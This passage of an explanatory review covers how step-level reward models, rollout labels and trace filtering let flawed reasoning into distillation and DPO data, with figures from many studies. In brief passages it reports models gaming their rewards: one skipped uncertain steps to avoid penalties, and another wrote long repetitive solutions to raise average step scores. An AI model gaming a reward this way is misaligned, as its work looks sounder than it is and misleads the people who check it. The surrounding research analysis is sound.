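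They fine-tuned GPT-2 (125 million parameters) on 30,000 such graphs and switched to per-step DPO at different points. Switching at iteration 60 or 200 sharply improved results on new graphs, but switching at iteration 580 did no better than further fine-tuning. By then the model had memorized the first moves, so its rollouts succeeded on the training graphs and did not distinguish the hard move from the easy ones.

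Over-training removed the benefit, although it didn't make per-step DPO worse than plain fine-tuning. In their mathematical experiments, the researchers stopped fine-tuning after two epochs instead of five, so that the policy was still under-trained when they sampled its solutions.

### Finding solutions that match a false answer

Rollout labels also depend on the reference answer being right. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) added noise to the answer labels by replacing the reference answers to 20% of their problems with 0, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over four rounds. Their DPO pairs compare whole solutions, not steps.

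The standard method samples several solutions per problem and trains the model to prefer one that matches the reference answer over one that doesn't. With 16 samples per problem, the model produced solutions matching the false reference answer in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% with two samples. These percentages appear to be shares of the corrupted problems, because the reported numbers of training pairs add up if they are. If so, about 15% of the pairs in the 16-sample run and 9% in the two-sample run favoured a false answer.

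Rao and colleagues compare heavy sampling to an adversary searching for flaws in the checker, but repetition alone would explain the gap. If each solution had a 2% chance of ending in 0, two samples would include at least one that did about 4% of the time, and sixteen samples about 28% of the time.

The accuracy results are less tidy:

| Method | Matches with false answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
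|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 samples | 4.3% | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| 16 samples | 28.1% | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| PACE | 4.9% | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

PACE, the researchers' own method, starts with two samples. If both fail, the model corrects one of them using the reference answer. PACE keeps the correction only if its reasoning still leads to that answer after the answer itself is removed.

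The two-sample run took in the fewest false pairs but ended lowest, well below the 17.9% that the untrained model scored in the main experiments, so the number of false pairs was a poor predictor of the damage here. Rao and colleagues attribute the low score to a shortage of usable pairs. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because with clean labels and 5,000 pairs each, two samples gave 21.3% and sixteen gave 21.4%.

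Heavy sampling causes errors even when the reference answers are right. Human experts rechecked solutions that the automatic checker had accepted. They rejected 28% on problems where the model needed two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, and 49% where it needed five to eight. If the model solves a problem with probability $\alpha$ and the checker accepts a share $\epsilon$ of wrong solutions, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is:

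$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon$ at 5%, about 5% of accepted solutions are wrong on a problem that the model solves half the time, and about 49% are wrong on one that it solves 5% of the time. On a fixed set of problems, the model's training data therefore gets cleaner as the model improves. But drawing extra samples brings in harder problems, where accepted solutions are more often wrong.

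### What happens over several rounds

Developers already run step-level methods in repeated rounds. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) describes a form of Step-DPO that samples new pairs from the current model in every round. In Zhang and colleagues' self-rewarding method, the current model also judges the pairs. The more detailed measurements of how errors develop come from answer-labelled training and from small models.

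Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own solutions that reached the right answer. They tested it with 128 samples on each of 1,163 problems, chosen because the model solved them only some of the time. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points, but the model no longer solved 106 problems that it had solved at the start. Repeated tests of an untrained copy produced a median of 8 such losses. Losses are more common on these borderline problems than they would be on others, and the researchers didn't check whether flawed steps caused the losses.

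They also replaced the reference answers with a majority vote among the model's own solutions. On a subset of 175 problems, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in three runs that differed only in their random seed. When they used the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning on a separate stream of problems, the model ended up repeating itself endlessly in all three runs. In one of them, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% while the model was breaking down, so accurate training labels did not guarantee that the model was still sound.

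Errors are easier to trace in small models on artificial tasks, where a program can check every label. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models learn to add numbers, then in each round label slightly longer sums to train on. Without effective filtering, mistakes in one round can cause more in the next until accuracy collapses, a process the paper calls an *error avalanche*.

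The researchers injected false sums in round 5 or round 20, then trained the models for five more rounds. The models tolerated errors up to a threshold, which was higher when the errors were injected in round 20. Answers that were nearly right, such as those with the last digit off by one or missing, did more harm than random numbers. This fits the concern that consistent errors are worse than random ones. The models also became less accurate over time on the sums they had mislabeled, so they were memorizing their mistakes. Many still went on to solve longer sums correctly.

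Errors in the parts of a solution can add up in a similar way. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, had small models find routes through single rooms, then joined those routes to label larger mazes. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on one room reached an average of 80.9% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. For addition, they joined the sums of separate blocks of digits, which gives a wrong label whenever a digit carries from one block to the next. After early gains, training on these labels made the model worse. Removing sums with such carries from the training data restored the improvement, and the model still learned to solve those sums.

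The 2025 study also compared checks on steps with checks on outcomes. Its models labelled ever longer maze routes, and a perfect checker tested either every move or only whether the route ended in the right place. Checking every move worked much better. Keeping only the routes that three separately trained models agreed on was about as effective as using the checker, and it required no reference answers. Agreement can remove mistakes that differ between models, but it would miss a mistake that all three have learned.

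## Which wrong steps survive filtering by process scores?

A filter based on step scores likewise misses the wrong steps that its scorer accepts. How many get through also depends on how the developer combines the scores and what share of the traces they keep.

### From step scores to training data

Process-filtered distillation usually has six stages:

1. The teacher writes several traces for each problem.
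2. If the answers are known, the developer discards traces that end in a wrong one.
3. A PRM or a language model scores every step.
4. The developer combines the step scores into one score per trace.
5. The developer keeps the best trace for each problem, or the top share of the whole collection.
6. The student imitates what is left.

A variant called masking replaces stages 4 and 5. The developer keeps the whole trace but excludes the steps judged wrong from the loss.

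The fourth stage can determine which trace ranks higher. In Maya's problem, suppose a flawed-correct trace contains "12 + 5 = 18" and then "20 − 18 = 3", and its four steps score 0.95, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.95. A sound trace in an unusual style scores 0.80, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.85.

| Trace score | Flawed-correct trace | Sound trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the step scores | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.75 |
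| Last step | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.38 |

Scoring each trace by its last step favours the flawed trace because "The answer is 3" is true. The mean ranks the sound trace higher here, but bad steps lower the mean less in a long trace. If the same two bad steps were among 38 steps scoring 0.95, the flawed trace would average 0.92 and score higher than the sound one.

Filtering by the minimum step score avoids this dilution but rejects sound traces more often. If the scorer mistakenly gives 2% of right steps a low score, at least one such score appears in about 8% of sound four-step traces and 55% of sound forty-step traces.

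*Athena* compared three of these rules, though it used them to pick the best of eight finished answers rather than to select training data. On 1,000 problems with images, accuracy was 75.2% with the minimum, 75.1% with the last step and 74.5% with the product. The choice of rule made little difference there, but the comparison left out the mean, which two of the studies below use.

### Why the highest scores are often too high

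Picking the highest of many noisy scores also picks traces whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose a trace's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally. The top score among eight traces is then about 2.0 standard deviations of quality above the average. Selection still helps in this case, but only half of that lead comes from higher quality.

Consistent scoring errors are worse. Suppose a false step appears in 5% of a teacher's solutions to a problem, and the scorer always rates solutions with that step above correct ones. The top-scoring solution then contains the false step 34% of the time when 8 solutions are sampled and 96% of the time when 64 are sampled.

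A stricter cut-off can have the same effect. In this invented collection of 10,000 traces, the scorer handles most errors well but overrates one rare kind:

| | All traces | Top half | Top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7,000 | 4,500 | 130 |
| Flawed, usually scored low | 2,850 | 350 | 0 |
| Flawed, overrated | 150 | 150 | 70 |
| Share flawed | 30% | 10% | 35% |

Keeping the top-scoring half cuts the flawed share by two thirds, but keeping only the top 2% makes the data worse than not filtering. The errors that the scorer overrated were only 1.5% of the collection, so a test of the scorer on ordinary traces could easily miss them.

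### What an answer check lets through

Many developers check answers before they score steps, so the filter mainly needs to catch flawed-correct traces, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Such traces are common. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B read right-answer solutions from three models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and it found unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of the solutions. *Beyond Correctness* reports a similar figure, 26.28%, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with Claude as the judge.

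The rate of flawed solutions among those with right answers varies with the type of question. Ding and colleagues also checked 20 right-answer solutions per test set by hand, all from a 32-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. They found flaws in 4 of the 20 for AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, 1 for AIME 2025, and 10 for GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Guessing from a few listed options succeeds far more often than guessing an AIME answer, which can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

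Even on a competition problem, a model can reach the right answer by coincidence. In one of their examples, Alice chooses a set of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest element is in hers. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the question asks for the sum of Alice's numbers. The model miscounted Bob's sets, tried the numbers 1 to 10, found that they didn't fit, and gave their sum, 55, anyway. Alice's actual set is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, which also adds up to 55.

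A step scorer can detect an arithmetic contradiction like that, but other flaws are gaps in the reasoning that contain no false statement. Of the 131 flaws that Mang and colleagues classified, 34 were unchecked conditions, 21 were general rules inferred from a few cases, and 18 were convenient assumptions, such as treating a triangle as equilateral when the largest one happens to be equilateral. In all three kinds, which make up more than half the total, every written line can be true, so a scorer that checks lines one at a time may approve them all.

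Ding and colleagues saw a model exploit this weakness during reinforcement learning. They rewarded each solution for the proportion of its steps before the first detected error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the others, which left more gaps in its reasoning.

Unproven assumptions and errors that do not affect the answer may be the hardest flaws to remove, based on results from Mang and colleagues. They trained a scorer to grade solutions from 0 to 10 against a marking scheme written for each problem, then used the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. Compared with a model trained only on answers, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and unchecked conditions fell by 51%, but unproven assumptions fell by only 22%. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.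 Filtering might not give the same pattern, because here the model could adapt to the scorer. Even so, 17.6% of solutions given the top grade of 10 were flawed.

### Should a filter remove every flawed trace?

Flawed-correct traces, which reach the right answer through flawed steps, can be useful to a weak model. Ding and colleagues tested this by treating these traces as wrong answers during reinforcement learning. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on AIME 2024. Their explanation is that a weak model rarely finds a sound solution, so flawed ones are its main source of right answers early in training, but later they only reinforce flawed reasoning.

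Their method, FAPO, gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a wrong one −1 and a flawed-correct one 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the same problem. A reward of 0 is above average while wrong solutions outnumber sound ones, so training encourages flawed-correct solutions at first and discourages them later. In a 32-billion-parameter model, FAPO raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 38.9% to 42.4% and lowered the flawed share of right answers from 15.5% to 7.1%.

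A filter applied only once can't adjust as the student improves. If every trace that reaches the right answer to a hard problem is flawed, the developer has to either keep a flawed trace or drop the problem.

### Removing half the traces and two-thirds of the flaws

*Beyond Correctness* directly measures how many flawed traces a process filter removes. Its filter, PROF, is part of an online reinforcement learning loop. For each problem, the current model writes a group of solutions, and a PRM scores their steps. PROF averages each solution's step scores and subtracts a penalty if the solution has only one step or too many. It then keeps the highest-scoring right-answer solutions, along with a similar number of wrong-answer solutions for GRPO to discourage.

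In a test on 2,000 samples, dropping the lower half of the right-answer solutions removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. For every 1,000 right-answer solutions, the arithmetic is:

| | Before | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 263 | 173 | 90 |
| Sound | 737 | 327 | 410 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

About 18% of the kept solutions are flawed, down from 26%. Dropping half of the solutions at random would have removed about half of the flawed ones, and filtering with the scorer removed about 16 percentage points more. It also removed 44% of the sound solutions.

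The main PRM in that study, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, did better in a test by Ding and colleagues, catching 83.5% of flawed-correct solutions in a set where people had marked the errors. The two tests used different solutions and judges, but PROF's averaging may explain part of the gap, since one bad step has little effect on a long solution's mean. The 72-billion-parameter version caught 91.0% of the flawed solutions, but about a quarter of the solutions it flagged were sound. Ding and colleagues note that scorers like this one often penalize trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

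PROF improved the trained models modestly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.9% accuracy over five benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and 51.7% with the best version of PROF. With a weaker PRM of 1.5 billion parameters, PROF still reached 51.0%. But adding the main PRM's scores to the reward, instead of filtering with them, reduced accuracy to 47.3%, and the model produced long, repetitive solutions that earned high average scores.

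Claude found flaws in 8% of the GRPO model's right answers to test problems and 6% of the PROF model's. The share was 26% before training, so most of the drop occurred without the filter. But Ding and colleagues trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning and found that the flawed share stayed near 30% throughout. They used a different judge and measured solutions to training problems, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

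One experiment in *Beyond Correctness* is closer to distillation because the model trained only on solutions with right answers. Sampling eight solutions per problem and filtering them down to four gave an average score of 39.3, compared with 37.8 for using all eight and 35.3 for sampling only four. The filter therefore seems to help imitation too, but *Beyond Correctness* doesn't report how many flawed solutions remained after filtering or how much the scores vary between training runs.

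### Masking single steps

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) filters steps instead of whole traces. The student is a software agent that repairs a program through a series of actions, such as opening files, editing code and running tests. Developers usually train such agents only on runs whose final code passes the tests. In this dataset, that would discard 61% of about 25,000 runs, including many useful actions.

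They took 5,000 successful runs and 5,000 failed ones. Claude Sonnet 4 acted as the critic and labelled each action in the failed runs as good, unnecessary or harmful, at a cost of 660 dollars. It did not know whether a run had succeeded. The student, a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion parameters, then trained on a weighted imitation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_i w_i\,\log\pi_\theta(s_i\mid c_i)$$

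The weight $w_i$ is 0 if the critic labeled action $s_i$ harmful and 1 otherwise. The prefix $c_i$ contains the task and everything that has happened so far, including masked actions and their results. The student can therefore learn how the teacher recovered from a mistake without learning to make that mistake.

Slinko and colleagues hand-labelled 444 steps from 20 runs and found that the critic flagged only 28.2% of the harmful ones, so about seven in ten harmful steps stayed in the loss. Of the steps it flagged, 60.4% were harmful, so about four in ten masked steps should have been kept.

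The researchers checked steps in failed runs by hand and classed up to 24% of them as mistakes. Given the critic's error rates, masking would lower that share only to about 19%. The critic flagged 7.1% of steps in the full set of failed runs. If it was equally accurate there, about 15% of the steps were harmful before masking and 12% afterwards.

The students nevertheless differed when tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

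| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 27.7% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| Both, without masking | 28.5% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in failed runs | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in all runs | 29.4% |

Compared with using successful runs alone, adding the failed runs without masks lowered the score by 2.4 points. Adding them with masks raised it by 1.3 points, or six or seven issues, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3. So a critic that misses most harmful steps may still make failed runs worth using. Perhaps it catches the most blatant ones, which may also be the most damaging to imitate.

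The size of the effect is harder to explain. On the mixed data, masking raised the score by 3.7 points. Yet if the critic was as precise there as in the hand-labelled runs, the truly harmful steps it masked made up only about 4% of all steps in the failed runs. When the researchers trained on failed runs alone, masking gained only 1.1 points. When they repeated that comparison with new training runs, the three unmasked models scored 27.7% to 29.1%, and the two masked ones scored 29.5% and 29.8%. If masking had no effect, the two masked models would still score highest by chance one time in ten. The researchers also didn't train a control with the same number of steps masked at random, so we can't tell how much the critic's choices mattered.

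Masking the successful runs as well lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, below the result for unmasked successful runs alone. One likely reason is that successful runs contain fewer harmful steps, so a larger share of the critic's flags are false alarms. The critic flagged 4.1% of steps in those runs. If its error rates were the same as those estimated for the failed runs, only about one in five flagged steps was harmful.

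The critic's instructions may have added to the problem. They defined harm by comparison with the shortest correct path, so opening an irrelevant file could count as harmful. An agent that doesn't yet know where the bug is has to look around, so masking those steps would remove examples of useful searching.

Chance could also have contributed to the 2.8-point drop. The drop is larger than the average difference of 1.1 points between models trained with different random seeds, but it appears to come from a single training run for each setting.

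### Choosing 1,000 traces from 59,000

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stricter filter, with mixed results. The researchers started with 59,000 traces from a Gemini reasoning model, each with a long thinking part, in which the model explores the problem, and a tidy final response. Four PRMs scored the steps. For each PRM, the researchers averaged the step scores in each trace and kept the top 1,000 traces, or 1.7% of the total. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each selection and compared the results with those from training on 1,000 random traces and on 1,000 chosen by people.

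| Who or what chose the traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 13.3% | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7% | 20.0% | 73.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| People | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |

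The student trained on the choices of Math-Shepherd's PRM, which learned from rollout labels, scored 6.7% on AIME 2025. That test had only 15 problems, so the student solved one, compared with three under random choice. On the other tests, it trailed random choice by one problem out of 30, three out of 500 and three out of 198. This PRM's choices were no better than random on these tests, but the differences are too small to show that they were worse.

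The other PRMs did better on the larger tests. The student solved 43 more MATH500 problems with the 72-billion-parameter PRM's selection than with the random one. People still matched or beat each of these PRMs on all four tests.

Zou and colleagues attribute the weak results to a mismatch between the scorers and the traces. Existing PRMs learned from tidy solutions, whereas thinking traces contain branches, backtracking and abandoned ideas. In one of their examples, a model solving a problem about two capacitors in series writes that it first considered the formula for a parallel circuit. A scorer could penalize this self-correction as an error.

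To test this explanation, they had the 72-billion-parameter PRM score only the final responses. The student then solved one more problem on AIME 2024, four more on MATH500 and three more on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are so small that they support the explanation only weakly. Scoring only the final responses also leaves the thinking part unchecked, although the student imitates it too.

The selection method could also have contributed to the result. PROF compares solutions to the same problem, but this test ranked traces from different problems together. Easy problems probably produce higher scores, so too many of a PRM's top 1,000 traces may come from them. The test therefore can't separate the effect of surviving errors from that of the problems chosen.

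Zou and colleagues then trained their own 7-billion-parameter PRM on thinking traces. Its scores combine a language model's judgement of each step, measures of how well the step fits the previous step and the final response, and a score for the overall strategy. Its selection beat the one made by people, scoring 84.8% against 78.8% on MATH500 and 47.5% against 41.4% on GPQA-Diamond. It also scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 33.3% on AIME 2025. However, in a separate experiment on how much weight to give the strategy score, no single setting matched all three reported mathematics results.

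A filter can produce a better student without removing more wrong steps. Mang and colleagues tested the same PRM as a detector of flawed-correct solutions, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flaws caught with the share of alarms that are right. The PRM scored about 0.38, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model with a list of common flaws in its prompt and 0.69 for their marking-scheme model. The PRM did best when any score below its maximum was treated as a sign of a flaw. The PRM may choose good training data for other reasons, such as clear structure or a useful strategy. Rewarding steps that resemble the final response could even help a wrong step survive if the response repeats the error.

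### Where ranking helped

*Athena* describes a much weaker filter. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote eight solutions per problem. The researchers removed near-duplicates and solutions with wrong answers, and kept only problems with two to six right answers out of eight. Their PRM then picked the best remaining solution for each problem, and they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these solutions.

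They tested the ranking step separately on 30,000 problems. Accuracy on MathVista, a set of 1,000 problems with images, rose from 68.1% to 68.7% after fine-tuning on the solutions without PRM ranking, and to 69.8% after fine-tuning only on the PRM's choices. Using 150,000 problems raised it to 71.4%. PRM ranking thus added 1.1 points, or 11 problems, in what appears to be a single comparison. The result is still encouraging because the student did better with fewer solutions per problem.

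Several conditions made it easier for this filter to work. The PRM was trained on unusually clean labels, which the researchers kept only when a weak and a strong model agreed. It chose among at most six solutions to the same problem, so rare errors that it overrated were less likely to be selected. The problems were also neither trivial nor nearly impossible for the model. But the researchers measured only the accuracy of the student's answers, so the share of flawed solutions among the PRM's choices is unknown.

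The labelling method may not carry over to models that produce long reasoning before answering. One such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, marked more than 98% of steps as correct when used as the strong labeller, because it usually reached the right answer even after a wrong step. A scorer trained on those labels would have very few examples of steps marked wrong.

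## Do students repeat the wrong steps they are trained on?

Students repeat wrong steps from their training traces, and their final answers often don't show it. But copying explains only part of their errors. In a 2026 audit of medical reasoning, a language-model judge found errors in half of a trained student's steps but only about a sixth of its teacher's.

### Copied, adopted and new errors

Suppose a teacher's trace for Maya's problem contains "12 + 5 = 18" and gets past the filter. A student trained on it could go wrong in several ways:

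- It copies the particular error, and writes "12 + 5 = 18" whenever that sum comes up.
- It adopts the type of error, and adds one too many in other sums, such as "13 + 6 = 20".
- It makes new errors while imitating the teacher's manner. The teacher might skip the working for 4 × 3, for example, and the student then skips it too and writes 14.

To test for copying, researchers can plant an error that the student almost never makes in a known share of the teacher's traces, then count how often the trained student makes it. Suppose that at some point in a trace the teacher makes the error with probability $q$ and the student with probability $p$. The average imitation loss there is:

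$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p=q$, so a student that copies perfectly makes the error as often as its teacher and no more often.

Only new problems can show whether a student has adopted a false rule. The test is whether the student gives the exact wrong answer the rule predicts, and whether it also applies the rule where it doesn't belong.

Detecting new errors requires comparing three error rates, measured by the same judge on the same questions: the teacher's, the student's before training, and the student's after training. If training only moves the student towards its teacher, the student's rate after training should fall between the other two. If it is higher than both, copying the teacher can't fully explain the increase.

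### Planted errors and false rules

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a simple task of scoring eight items and returning them as a list. They fine-tuned teachers to end the list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs. Before training on these outputs, students almost never made this error. Afterward, six students made it in about 19% to 23% of samples, compared with 19% to 22% for the teachers. A missing list item isn't a reasoning error, but the loss treats all tokens alike, so it should train students to copy both kinds of error.

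A test that always takes the most likely token can miss such an error, as it can with a reversed pair. Such a test missed the error in the Qwen3 student, and the researchers recommend also checking sampled outputs.

They also tested *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own outputs and the teacher grades every token. One form of grading trains the student towards the token the teacher would have chosen, and it passed on the error within 42 updates. The other form grades only the tokens the student wrote, and it passed on almost nothing in that time, because a student that rarely makes the error is rarely graded on it. With five times as many updates, this second form passed on the error in three of eight Qwen3 runs. Qwen3 students that already made the error in about 0.1% of samples acquired it within the original 42 updates.

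The best evidence on adopted errors comes from research on simulating pupils. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on algebra solutions that contained a known misconception. One such misconception is multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5. Models trained on a single misconception also used it on problems it did not apply to, and became worse at solving them. When correct solutions made up as little as a quarter of the training data, the models used the misconception only on the problems it applied to.

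Filtered training data is mostly correct, so the effect of a false rule that gets through the filter would probably also stay mostly within the problems it applies to. If the rule is rare, the model might not learn it. When Liu and colleagues taught ten misconceptions at once, the models did not reliably learn them from 5 to 80 examples of each. In all these experiments, training on the wrong final answers without the steps never taught the misconception, however many examples the models saw.

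### Right answers after deliberately wrong steps

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) varied whether the steps were correct while keeping every final answer right. They used questions about a text passage, each of which a program can split into two steps. One test set, CoTemp QA, includes questions such as which employer a man worked for while he was at a certain university. The classification step names the kind of question, such as "during" or "overlap", and the retrieval step quotes the fact that answers it.

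One group of students trained on correct traces. The other trained on traces with a wrong category and a wrong fact, followed by the right answer. In each cell below, the figure for correct traces comes first and the figure for wrong traces second:

| Test set and student | Answers right | Classification step right | Retrieval step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 52.9% / 63.9% | 47.1% / 20.4% | 79.0% / 56.9% |
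| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% / 45.6% | 39.1% / 18.8% | 79.4% / 73.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% / 79.3% | 60.0% / 21.6% | 81.2% / 75.5% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% / 20.3% | 60.4% / 6.9% | 40.6% / 52.5% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.7% / 28.9% | 59.9% / 20.0% | 21.4% / 43.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 94.4% / 95.2% | 60.6% / 17.8% | 24.7% / 0% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.4% / 86.2% | 61.7% / 3.5% | 24.7% / 0% |

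Training on wrong traces lowered accuracy on the classification step in all seven comparisons, by 20 to 58 percentage points. Answer accuracy fell in only four comparisons and rose in the other three. For the two small models on CoTemp QA, a developer who looked only at the answers would have chosen the versions with worse reasoning.

The retrieval results are harder to interpret. On bAbI, students trained on wrong facts never quoted the right one, as expected if they copied their training traces faithfully. But on CoTemp QA they quoted the right fact more than half the time, and on MARCO they did so more often than students trained on correct facts. Bhambri and colleagues don't explain this, so the classification step is the safer evidence.

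Wrong traces may not have improved the answers much. On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B reached 60.3% accuracy when trained on answers without traces, so it is more surprising that training on correct traces reduced its accuracy to 52.9%. A likely reason is that a student trained on correct traces learns to rely on the steps it writes, and this one got the classification step wrong more than half the time. Wrong traces would not teach that reliance. The small students trained on wrong traces showed no statistically significant link between right steps and right answers, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the two are independent.

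A student trained on wrong steps can still answer correctly only if it can find the answer without its trace, for example when the answer is in the passage. In multi-step arithmetic, each line depends on the one before it. Setlur and colleagues found that a model's answers to such problems got worse when they inserted misleading steps into its own solutions.

### Traces that end in a wrong answer

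Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, asked what a student needs from long reasoning traces, in which a model explores, doubts and backtracks. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 traces from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and altered the traces in different ways:

| Training traces | Average over four tests | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
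| None (the starting model) | 56.7% | 84.8% |
| Right answers | 66.3% | 89.2% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% | 88.6% |
| Half of all digits random | 64.2% | 87.6% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 85.6% |
| All digits random | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% | 85.6% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 81.8% |

Traces with wrong answers improved students about two-thirds as much as traces with right answers. Shuffling all the steps removed the whole improvement, even though it doesn't change whether each statement is true. The researchers conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than its content.

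That conclusion is a little too strong. The average gives AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the same weight as MATH500, which has 500. On MATH500 alone, randomizing 70% of the digits removed more than four-fifths of the gain. The average also overstates the harm from wrong answers, because most of the 3.2-point gap comes from three AIME problems. So there is solid evidence that wrong-answer traces are useful, but weaker evidence that false arithmetic hardly matters.

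Random digits also do less harm than the same number of most other errors would, because they contradict one another from trace to trace and leave the student no false rule to learn. Step scorers tend to make consistent errors, which this experiment did not test.

A trace that ends in a wrong answer may still consist mostly of sound steps, and a later study suggests that those steps make it useful. In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) had a teacher write a brief solution, then asked it separately to derive, check and if necessary correct each step. Students trained on unfiltered data did better than students trained only on traces with right answers, though the paper gives no figures for that comparison.

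In a more specific test on GSM8K, adding wrong-answer traces with many valid steps to a set of right-answer traces raised the accuracy of four students by 0.6 to 1.5 points, or about 8 to 20 problems out of 1,319. Adding wrong-answer traces with few valid steps lowered it for all four. Extra data can't explain why the two additions had opposite effects, though it might explain the gain alone. Filtering traces by final answer removes both kinds, so it discards useful steps in problems like these.

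Steps that lead nowhere may also hinder small student models. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, trained three small models on 10,000 traces that contained abandoned attempts, and again on 10,000 that did not. The models generally did better, and wrote shorter solutions, when trained on the traces without abandoned attempts. Teachers probably abandon more attempts on harder problems, so differences between the problems could explain part of these results.

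Two differences may explain the seemingly conflicting result from Li, Cao and colleagues, who found that deleting steps did great harm. Deletion leaves gaps that are absent from a trace that never went wrong. The students also differed in size, and a 32-billion-parameter model may get more out of examples of backtracking.

### A student that makes more errors than its teacher

The medical audit in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a student's steps before and after distillation. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 write solutions to questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. They kept the solutions with right answers, without filtering the steps, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them.

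Training improved the student on the usual measures. On 1,273 test questions, its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and from 72.9% to 76.3% with a single attempt. Its confidence also matched its accuracy better than before.

The researchers then had another language model, Kimi-K2.6, check one trace per question. They gave it the question, the correct answer and a single step, and told it to ignore tone and look only for factual errors. It found errors in 30.6% of steps before training and 50.3% after, leaving out steps it declined to rate. The rate for the teacher's traces was 17.3%.

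The share of wrong steps rose partly because the trained student wrote shorter traces, with fewer correct steps. Based on the published counts, the average trace went from about 2.4 wrong steps and 5.6 correct ones to 3.2 of each. The number of wrong steps therefore rose by about a third.

The error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on the 784 questions where the audited traces from both before and after training reached the right answer, so checking final answers would not have revealed the problem. A developer who trained another model on this student's right-answer traces would be training it on many false medical claims.

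#### Is the judge reliable?

A clinical expert checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The expert found error rates of 27.4% for the student before training, 40.7% for the student after training and 2.4% for the teacher. If the expert saw about 50 steps from each model, chance could easily explain the 13-point rise after training, but not the 38-point gap between the trained student and its teacher.

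The researchers also checked whether the judge could have been misled. When they hid the correct answer from it, there was still a rise from 28.8% to 46.2%. The gap also remained when they rewrote the untrained student's numbered steps as prose and the trained student's prose as an outline. It appeared in both early and late steps, so it can't come only from early mistakes that cause later ones.

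The direction of the change is well supported, but its size is much less certain. With two smaller judge models, the measured error rate rose by 8 to 14 points, reaching 17% to 26% after training rather than 50%. These judges left more than half of the steps unrated, and if all of those steps were correct, the increase under the strict instructions would nearly vanish. The claim that half the steps are wrong depends on Kimi-K2.6.

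#### Why copying isn't enough

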